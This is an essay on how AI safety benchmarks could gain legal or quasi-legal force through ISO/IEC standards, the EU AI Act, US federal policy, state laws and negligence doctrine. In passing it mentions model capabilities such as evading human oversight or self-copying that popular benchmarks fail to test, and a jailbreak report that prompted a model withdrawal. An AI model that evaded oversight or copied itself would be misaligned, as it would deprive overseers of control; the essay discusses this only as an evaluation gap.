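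ISO/IEC 42003 could also put some pressure on companies to use benchmarks, through auditors. Companies already hire outside auditors to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, under rules that ISO/IEC has drafted for the auditors. MLCommons wants 42003 to show how benchmarks fit into every stage of managing an AI system. If it succeeds, auditors may start asking for benchmark results, although 42003 is guidance on 42001 and can't add requirements to it.

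### Correction and delay

Formal review could still improve the benchmarks, as the British work on limit gauges improved Whitworth's thread. AILuminate's equivalent of a tolerance would be a limit on the judge's errors, or at least a requirement to publish them beside each grade. Such a rule would fit in Part 8, which ISO/IEC intends to cover how testers analyse, interpret and document results. National standards bodies will also be able to comment on the draft, including those from countries whose languages and customs AILuminate neglected.

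If a committee wrote today's prompts or thresholds into a standard, they could be out of date before the final vote. Part 3 had been in preparation for almost four years by August 2026, whereas OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after its launch.

Referring to a benchmark without copying it would avoid some of this, but the effect depends on whether the reference has a date. Under ISO and IEC rules, a dated normative reference covers only that edition, while an undated one covers the latest edition. If a standard required AILuminate 1.0 through a dated reference, companies following the standard would have to keep using that version after MLCommons had replaced it, even though MLCommons' policy is that results from replaced versions are obsolete and that nobody should use them to assess safety.

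An undated reference would keep the test current, but it would let MLCommons change an international requirement without a vote by the countries that approved it. A system that had passed could then fail because of a stricter judge or a new reference model. The committee would also have trouble reviewing a test whose prompts and judge are secret, since each national delegation that saw them could leak them.

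MLCommons proposes that ISO set broad objectives by consensus and that benchmark organisations turn them into precise measures that can change quickly. This is probably the best arrangement for a field that moves so fast. But it leaves the decisions that affect a developer most, such as which answers count as unsafe and how many of them are too many, to benchmark organisations, whose membership is narrower than ISO's.

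### Who can sit on both bodies

MLCommons encourages its supporters to take part in ISO's work because "standards are made by those in the room." People join that work through their national standards bodies, and can join the AILuminate working group without paying dues. Staff time is the larger expense. If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year and spends one day a week on ISO's work and another on the working group, the employer pays $100,000 a year, plus travel to meetings such as the ISO committee's 2025 meeting in Sydney. Nvidia or Google could easily afford this, but a charity might have to give up another project.

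Free entry has brought in people whom the dues would have kept out. Researchers from Makerere University in Uganda helped write AILuminate, as did Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that wrote Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. Many of their co-authors work for companies such as Nvidia, Meta, Google and Intel, some of which make the chatbots that AILuminate grades. Büthe and Mattli found that firms tend to dominate formal standards bodies too. If the same few companies supply the experts for both MLCommons and ISO, ISO's approval of a benchmark is less independent than it appears.

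Singapore's role shows how closely benchmark-making and standard-setting can overlap. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, set up the AI Verify Foundation, which helped develop AILuminate. The same agency put forward part 8, which, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, builds on its own testing tools. MLCommons is helping to write part 8 while publishing benchmarks that users may judge by it. The agency and MLCommons know the subject as well as anyone, and a committee without them would probably write a worse standard. But they also have an interest in what the standard says. Hulme noticed in 1905 that manufacturers each expected the committee to adopt their own system, and even then Whitworth was not a member of the threads committee.

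## The EU AI Act: benchmarks in law while the standards are late

International standards mention MLCommons's benchmarks only as examples, so nobody has to use them. The European Union's AI Act could give a benchmark much more force. Following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements that the standard covers, so developers would have a strong reason to run any test it required.

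The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that it regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to their capabilities. Both sets of rules depend on measurement, but none of the provisions below names a benchmark:

| Provision | Subject | What it specifies about tests |
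|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | Accuracy of high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level |
| Article 15(2) | Ways to measure accuracy and robustness | The Commission must encourage benchmarks |
| Article 51 | Which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk | Indicators and benchmarks, or a limit on training computation |
| Annex XIII | Criteria for the Commission's own designations | Benchmark results are one of seven criteria |
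| Article 55 | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art |

### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

A system counts as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose in an area such as education, policing or public services. It also counts if it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as an MRI scanner. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose.

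*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request for standards defined "accuracy" as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is broader than the percentage of right answers. The company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, chooses the metrics and must justify them in its technical documentation. It must also state the expected accuracy, both overall and for the particular groups of people the system will affect.

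In most cases the provider then assesses its own compliance. National authorities can check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but providers don't have to use any that result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

Another paragraph of Article 15 may do more to create a common test. It requires providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Once every maker of exam-marking software has to publish a score, schools will want to compare the scores, which will give the makers a reason to settle on the same test even though the law doesn't require one.

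### Four choices behind one score

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no accuracy score is purely technical, because someone has to choose the metrics, balance them against each other, pick the data to measure them on and decide what result is good enough. Their example is an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could get about the same score by classifying everyone as healthy.

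Made-up figures show how this works. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 people have melanoma, and compare three systems:

| System | Melanomas found | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Selective | 12 of 20 | 20 | 99.7% |
| Sensitive | 18 of 20 | 300 | 97.0% |

Accuracy ranks the useless system first because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The share of melanomas found would rank the sensitive system first. But that metric alone would give a perfect score to a system that flagged everybody, so the provider needs a second metric and a way to weigh the two. The sensitive system finds six more melanomas than the selective one but raises 280 more false alarms. The sensitive system is better only if missing one melanoma is worse than about 47 false alarms, and a statistician has no special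 authority to decide that.

The choice of test data can reverse the ranking. In a specialist clinic where a fifth of the patients had melanoma, the sensitive system would score 95.6% and the selective one 91.8%. An average can also hide a weak result for a minority. If 95% of the melanoma photographs in a test showed light skin, a system that found 92% of those melanomas but only half of those on darker skin would still find about 90% overall.

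Finally, someone has to set the pass mark, which means little unless the rule also sets a minimum number of test cases. Suppose a regulator required a system to find 90% of melanomas. If the test had only 20 melanomas, a system that finds 80% in the long run would pass by luck about one time in five.

A harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, should help providers select and validate their metrics and document the results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out a procedure and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. That is sensible, since no single pass mark could suit both detecting melanoma and marking exams. But two competing providers could then both comply using tests whose results can't be compared.

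### When a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which developers and the Commission can judge with "indicators and benchmarks". As a simpler test, the law also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

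As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

that is, 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and fall just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and go over.

Training computation is a crude measure of capability, because a developer with better data or methods can get the same ability from less of it. But it has advantages over a test score. If a high score brought extra duties, a developer might be tempted to hold its model back. A fixed score would also date quickly, since an MMLU score that only the leading models could reach in 2023 would now catch many ordinary ones.

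The Commission can also designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its number of users and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. Article 51 lets the Commission change the computing limit and add benchmarks through a delegated act. This is a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. A delegated act is the shortest route for a named benchmark to enter the Act, and it doesn't involve a standards body.

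### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests. The Act doesn't identify these protocols. Until a harmonised standard covers the duty, developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025.

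Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. It can therefore ignore the Code more easily than a law, but doing so means more work and less certainty.

Under the Code's chapter on safety, signatories should run evaluations that are valid, reproducible and at least state of the art. The suitable methods it lists include benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The developer chooses the tests and defines the levels of risk it will accept.

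Benchmark scores have a more definite role in one part of the Code. A developer may test a new model less if it is similar to one already judged safe. One of the conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which the developer still chooses.

The phrase "state of the art" gives common practice some legal weight, as negligence law can. If all the other leading developers ran a particular test of biological weapons knowledge, a company that used only an older, easier test would struggle to call its evaluation state of the art. A company could still defend a different test by showing it was better.

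### What the popular tests leave out

The benchmarks developers already use would be poor evidence of compliance with most of these duties. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the Code's list of things that can make a model dangerous. The list has 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

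They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used. From these they chose MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam as a newer example. A language model then sorted each question by the capability or propensity it tested, if any. To check the sorting, people labelled a sample of 597 questions.

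On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance.

That conclusion is sound, but the percentages are less reliable. The two leading categories account for almost 93% of the relevant questions, leaving about 7% for everything else, including bias. Yet BBQ, one of the six benchmarks, is entirely about bias and makes up 30% of all the questions. If the shares add up to 100%, the language model must have put many of BBQ's questions in other categories. This may be because BBQ often asks about something the text doesn't reveal, so a biased guess also looks like a hallucination.

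The size of the collection is misleading too. Only about 14,000 of the 115,700 questions it takes from MMLU belong to the exam itself. The rest are apparently practice questions that come with the data, and developers don't report scores on those.

Some dangerous capabilities are completely absent from the benchmarks Prandi and colleagues studied, partly because of which tests they included. They left out coding benchmarks, which provide some evidence of whether a model can do AI research, and SecureBio's biological tests, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Still, an exam question can hardly show whether a model would evade oversight, because that depends on what the model does when it has tools and some freedom to act.

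### How a standard gains legal effect

Article 40 gives harmonised standards their role in the Act. In a reply to the EU's ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission described the process, which the EU has used for product safety since 1985:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For AI, it chose CEN and CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers but can't vote.
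3. Outsiders can comment on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal duties and fits the request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does following the standard bring a presumption of conformity.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

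The Commission's checklist for AI standards would rule out some popular benchmarks. It requires tests to be reproducible, show compliance objectively and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Chatbot Arena's ranking would have difficulty meeting these requirements because visitors in another month would ask different questions and might vote differently. A fixed exam would meet them more easily, but a reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing.

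Under Article 41, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is due within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good. Once a harmonised standard is available, the Commission repeals the specifications it replaces.

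Britain's Board of Trade did something similar in the 1880s, when it imposed a wire gauge on a trade that couldn't agree on one. The Commission could in theory put an existing benchmark into a common specification. But in February 2026 it said it had no plans to write common specifications for AI, although it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance, which can help a provider but gives no presumption of conformity.

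*Common Specifications*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It raises concerns about copyright too, which would also matter for a benchmark because somebody owns the questions.

### Late standards, later duties

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission made its first formal request in 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission issued an amended request later that year, after the Act had become law.

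In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up work on the standards. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a favourable enquiry without the usual final vote. By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standards for the Act, and it told the ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay.

The EU then postponed the high-risk duties. They had been due to start in August 2026 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for those in regulated products. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This gives providers 16 more months in the first case and 12 in the second, and delays protection for people affected by the systems by the same amount. The duties will start on the new dates even if the standards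 are unfinished.

One standard, EN 18286:2026, is ready. It describes a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to keep its product in order. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article by the German consultancy Dr. Datenschutz, dates it to the summer of 2026. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal. Providers that follow it therefore gain a presumption of conformity.

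The progress of the other standards is less clear. The one on accuracy and robustness was still a draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues described it in 2026. EN 18286 can't take its place because Article 17, the provision on quality management, requires providers to have testing procedures but doesn't set a result, so a provider with excellent procedures could still have an inaccurate product.

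The Commission had also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, could satisfy Article 17, but decided that it couldn't because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas an ISO management standard starts from the organisation's own objectives. The standard's formal approval by an international body was not enough, so a benchmark that developers wrote to compare their models could easily fail for the same reason.

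### Who is in the room

A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see such standards. The ruling does not cover drafts or meeting minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that nobody could check whom the experts represented.

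In its reply, the European Commission said that CEN and CENELEC's online platform showed which national standards body had appointed each expert, but no other affiliation. The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This doesn't settle the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and outsiders can't check the answers against a list of employers.

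The Commission had better evidence that smaller interests have some influence. The EU pays for groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms to take part in standards work. The consumer group alone receives grants averaging €1.37 million a year. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard. At MLCommons, by contrast, a large consumer charity would have to pay for a membership without a vote.

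In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's oversight of harmonised standards, and judged that the Commission properly reviewed their substance before approving them.

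On 27 November, Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure more transparency at the organisations that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to comply, because an ombudsman's requests are not legally binding.

Open committee records would help outsiders judge a benchmark in a standard. Without the minutes, they couldn't tell whether the committee had chosen a test because it was valid or because the largest companies already did well on it.

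### A possible way in for outside specifications

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting. According to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, it would replace the regulation that has governed the system since 2012. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomes the proposal partly because it would make it easier for open-source groups to enter the system.

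The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes several changes that could help a benchmark from outside the formal system. The proposed law would allow wider use of external technical specifications "under defined conditions". Standards organisations other than the three recognised ones could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could also use interim outputs (work from an unfinished standard) to help show that a product complies.

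AI testing is specialised, and it is fairly urgent because duties start in December 2027. But a particular benchmark would not qualify just because a standard is needed. The conditions might resemble those in the existing regulation, which lets the Commission identify outside specifications for information technology, mainly for public purchasing. These specifications must come from a non-profit membership organisation that works openly and by consensus, and they must have market acceptance and a commitment to long-term maintenance.

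If the new conditions were similar, MLCommons would have a fair chance of meeting them as an organisation, but Arena and Cognition would not, because they are private companies that control their own tests. SWE-bench Verified had market acceptance but no membership body to support it, and a commitment to maintain it might have exposed its faults sooner.

AILuminate would face another difficulty, because the existing rules also require a specification to be publicly available. The proposed law would strengthen free access to standards developed under EU law. MLCommons could publish its method, but publishing its secret prompts would defeat their purpose. A law could refer to the method and let an independent laboratory hold the prompts. The public would then have to trust the laboratory's judgment of whether the prompts were any good.

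The Commission expects its changes to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. AI benchmarks often go out of date sooner than that, so interim outputs might be the more useful change for AI. However, a company that relied on a draft could end up following outdated requirements if the committee changed its mind.

The proposal has no legal effect yet, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. They may also change it, including the conditions for outside specifications. The AI Act took about three years to get through this process and the 2026 amendment took about eight months, so it is unclear whether the new rules will arrive before the high-risk duties begin. Small firms were still asking for changes on 3 December, when SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other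 business groups, supported the aims but called for stronger representation. The conditions matter to small firms because larger companies could settle the content of an outside specification before it reaches them.

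## The United States: industry practice, government testing and the courts

The United States has no equivalent for AI of the EU's presumption of conformity, and Congress has not passed a general law on testing AI models. A benchmark could still become binding through government purchasing, state law, White House pressure or a lawsuit. None of these routes requires a standards body to approve the benchmark first.

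### What federal agencies may put in a contract

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they can. An agency may use other standards if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out the detailed policy and defines a voluntary consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals process and decisions by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

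Arena and Cognition plainly don't qualify. MLCommons comes closer, but it released the first version of AILuminate without a public comment period.

However, the policy's main purpose is to stop agencies from writing their own specifications when a good consensus standard already exists. If no suitable one exists, an agency may consider a private standard from outside the consensus process. An agency buying a chatbot could therefore already require a grade on AILuminate. The contract would bind only the supplier, although a large enough order might persuade other developers to take the test too, much as the US Navy's orders helped Sellers's thread. Once a consensus body produced a suitable test, federal policy would favor that test over AILuminate.

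### NIST's guidance on running benchmarks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the agency best placed to choose a test. Its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, took part in the screw thread talks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 NIST was using the abbreviation CAISSI.

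The centre's main document on benchmarks is a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for the technical staff who test language models and AI agents. The draft covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, select and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. It resembles the rules on limit gauges more than Whitworth's table of sizes, because it concerns careful measurement and leaves the choice of test to the user.

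NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider the reliability of AI agents, because an accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent will succeed consistently.

People have started to rely on the draft anyway. In July, an international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. The same sentence recommends a protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two research papers. The unfinished government draft has much the same standing in this document as the private ones, and all four are gaining influence through use.

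NIST has not chosen a preferred benchmark, and some of its other work makes a common one less likely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This should improve construct validity, since a hospital can test what its own staff need, but two hospitals' results may be impossible to compare. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST has also launched an evaluation programme that grades models on data only NIST holds.

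In November the centre asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group the system and another only ordinary tools such as the internet, then comparing how well each does. This takes longer than running a benchmark but addresses the question a safety official cares about much more directly.

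A private benchmark could enter government use through the centre's partnerships. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. NIST has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a government platform for AI tools. If that evaluation required a minimum score on DualChem, developers who wanted federal customers would have to meet it, but there is no sign of such a requirement so far.

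### A classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives benchmarks a more definite role than any of NIST's guidance. It works in three steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
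2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Participation is voluntary for the developer, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The benchmark determines which models the scheme covers, but the order sets no score that a model must reach, or stay below, before its developer may release it.

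The public knows little more about the framework. The agencies finished it by the August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September the government released 132 pages of records after Protect Democracy sued for them, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

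The administration's actions in June and July cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which were unavailable for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

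The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is a liberal advocacy group. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions. But the inference is reasonable, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's product will think hard before refusing a request.

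As far as is known, no test decided either case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that the action against Anthropic was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, and that it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. The NSA may since have begun applying a careful test consistently to every model, but developers' customers have no way to find out whether it has.

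Secrecy prevents contamination, and it also avoids publishing detailed tests of hacking ability that might help hackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some details should stay classified but points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with secret methods of assessment. She suggests publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict whether their models will need one. She adds that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told NIST's centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, which would have removed one of the few public sources for comparison with the secret results.

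The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, but the centres would act much like the independent auditor that Chatbot Arena lacks.

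### "Industry-consensus best practices"

California's SB 53 is much more open about what developers must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. That compute threshold is ten times the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

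Such a company must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, the framework must describe how the company approaches, among other things, "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices", but since it lists them separately from national and international standards, the phrase presumably means something less formal than either.

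A developer would face two difficulties in arguing that running a popular benchmark is a best practice on which most of the industry agrees. First, there is hardly any agreement on safety tests, as Baack and colleagues' survey of the 2025 announcements showed. Second, a widely used test may not be the "best" practice. SWE-bench Verified, for example, would be hard to defend as such after OpenAI's audit, however many companies still ran it.

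Even if a benchmark counted as a best practice, the law would not require a company to run it, only to describe its approach to incorporating best practices. A company could write that it had considered a well-known test and rejected it because the answers were public, and this would arguably describe its approach better than a list of scores would.

The law can still make a benchmark binding indirectly. A large developer must follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. So if a company's framework promises a particular biological weapons test before every major release, skipping the test could be unlawful. The company can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A benchmark could spread this way if companies copied one another's frameworks, although a cautious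 lawyer would probably advise promising "appropriate evaluations" without naming tests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) compared SB 53 with the bill that New York's legislature had passed. That bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. To decide what was reasonable, a court would naturally have looked at which tests other developers ran.

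Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and centred it on a published framework. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. The amended act puts more pressure on companies to report problems, but it gives a court less reason to decide which tests a careful developer would run.

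Congress could still extend these rules to the whole country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law, override the states, and make NIST's centre the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and let agencies start setting formal standards and hold companies to them. Those standards could draw on best practices that had emerged from the companies' own commitments. As with Whitworth's thread, official approval would follow use, except that the official standard would be compulsory.

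### Tugs without radios

A person injured by an AI system could also sue its developer for negligence. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. The classic American authority for this rule is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932.

In March 1928 the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and some other tugs that received them took shelter. These two tugs had no working receivers, and their owners argued that the industry had not generally adopted receivers.

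Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and heavily loaded barges were especially vulnerable to storms. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He also noted that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had receivers and others didn't, so he thought a court could at least say that those who had found the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

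The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy, which is a question of maritime law, but American courts and law schools have long applied Hand's reasoning to negligence in general.

Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot after running only the usual tests, including AILuminate, on which the chatbot earns a grade of Very Good. The chatbot then recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and adds a warning to consult a doctor. A patient follows the advice and is badly hurt. AILuminate's developers have said publicly that such a warning is enough to pass. If a few competitors had paid pharmacists to check their chatbots' doses, the patient's lawyer could argue that the company should have done the same, just as the court in The T.J. Hooper held that tugboats should have carried working radios even though most tug owners didn't supply them.

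Hand later offered a way to think about such cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

A test can prevent harm only from the faults it finds, so the right-hand side must also include the test's chance of finding the fault. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the chatbot has a fault that will cause $50 million of injuries, and the pharmacists would find it 60% of the time. Their check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 million = $600,000, so if it costs $200,000, the company should have paid for it. If the check would find the fault only 10% of the time, it prevents an expected loss of $100,000, and skipping it was reasonable.

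Courts rarely have figures this neat, but the calculation shows why popularity is only indirect evidence. A test that every developer runs has little value on the right-hand side if it almost never finds the fault, while an unusual test that finds it most of the time may be worth a great deal. Construct validity matters here again, because the calculation puts a monetary value on it.

The patient would still have to prove causation by showing that the check would probably have revealed the error and that the company would probably have corrected it. Causation was easier to prove with the tugs, because other masters had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Lawyers would also argue over whether the company owed the patient a duty of care and whether the patient should have heeded the warning.

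A developer that skips a common test faces the opposite problem, because the patient's lawyer can ask why it ignored a check that all its rivals thought worthwhile. The developer may have a good answer, such as a published audit that found the test broken, but defending that answer before a judge or jury usually costs more than running the test. Negligence law therefore gives companies a reason to run popular tests even when they doubt them, and a separate reason to run better ones.

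In an American negligence case, complying with a private consensus standard is normally stronger evidence of reasonable care than following custom, but it is still only evidence, and the court can find that the standard required too little.

### Borrowed authority

California lists "industry-consensus best practices" alongside national and international standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, think this kind of association is dangerous. In other fields, they argue, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation usually comes first and then takes the place of the missing standard.

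Formal standards get their authority from technical expertise and from a process that gives affected parties a say. Abdu and Jacobs argue that when companies and officials describe evaluations in the language of standards, the evaluations gain the same authority without the process. People come to see them as neutral, written by experts in the subject, and equally suitable for everyone. But a test of child safety or election misinformation depends on contested judgements about which harms matter, and the people who wrote it may be experts only in AI.

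The company that writes the test also gains. If creating a safety evaluation counts as proof of safety expertise, AI developers become the natural people to regulate AI. The public may then believe that someone has dealt with a risk when no one has decided how much risk is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs call the result "unearned authority and legitimacy".

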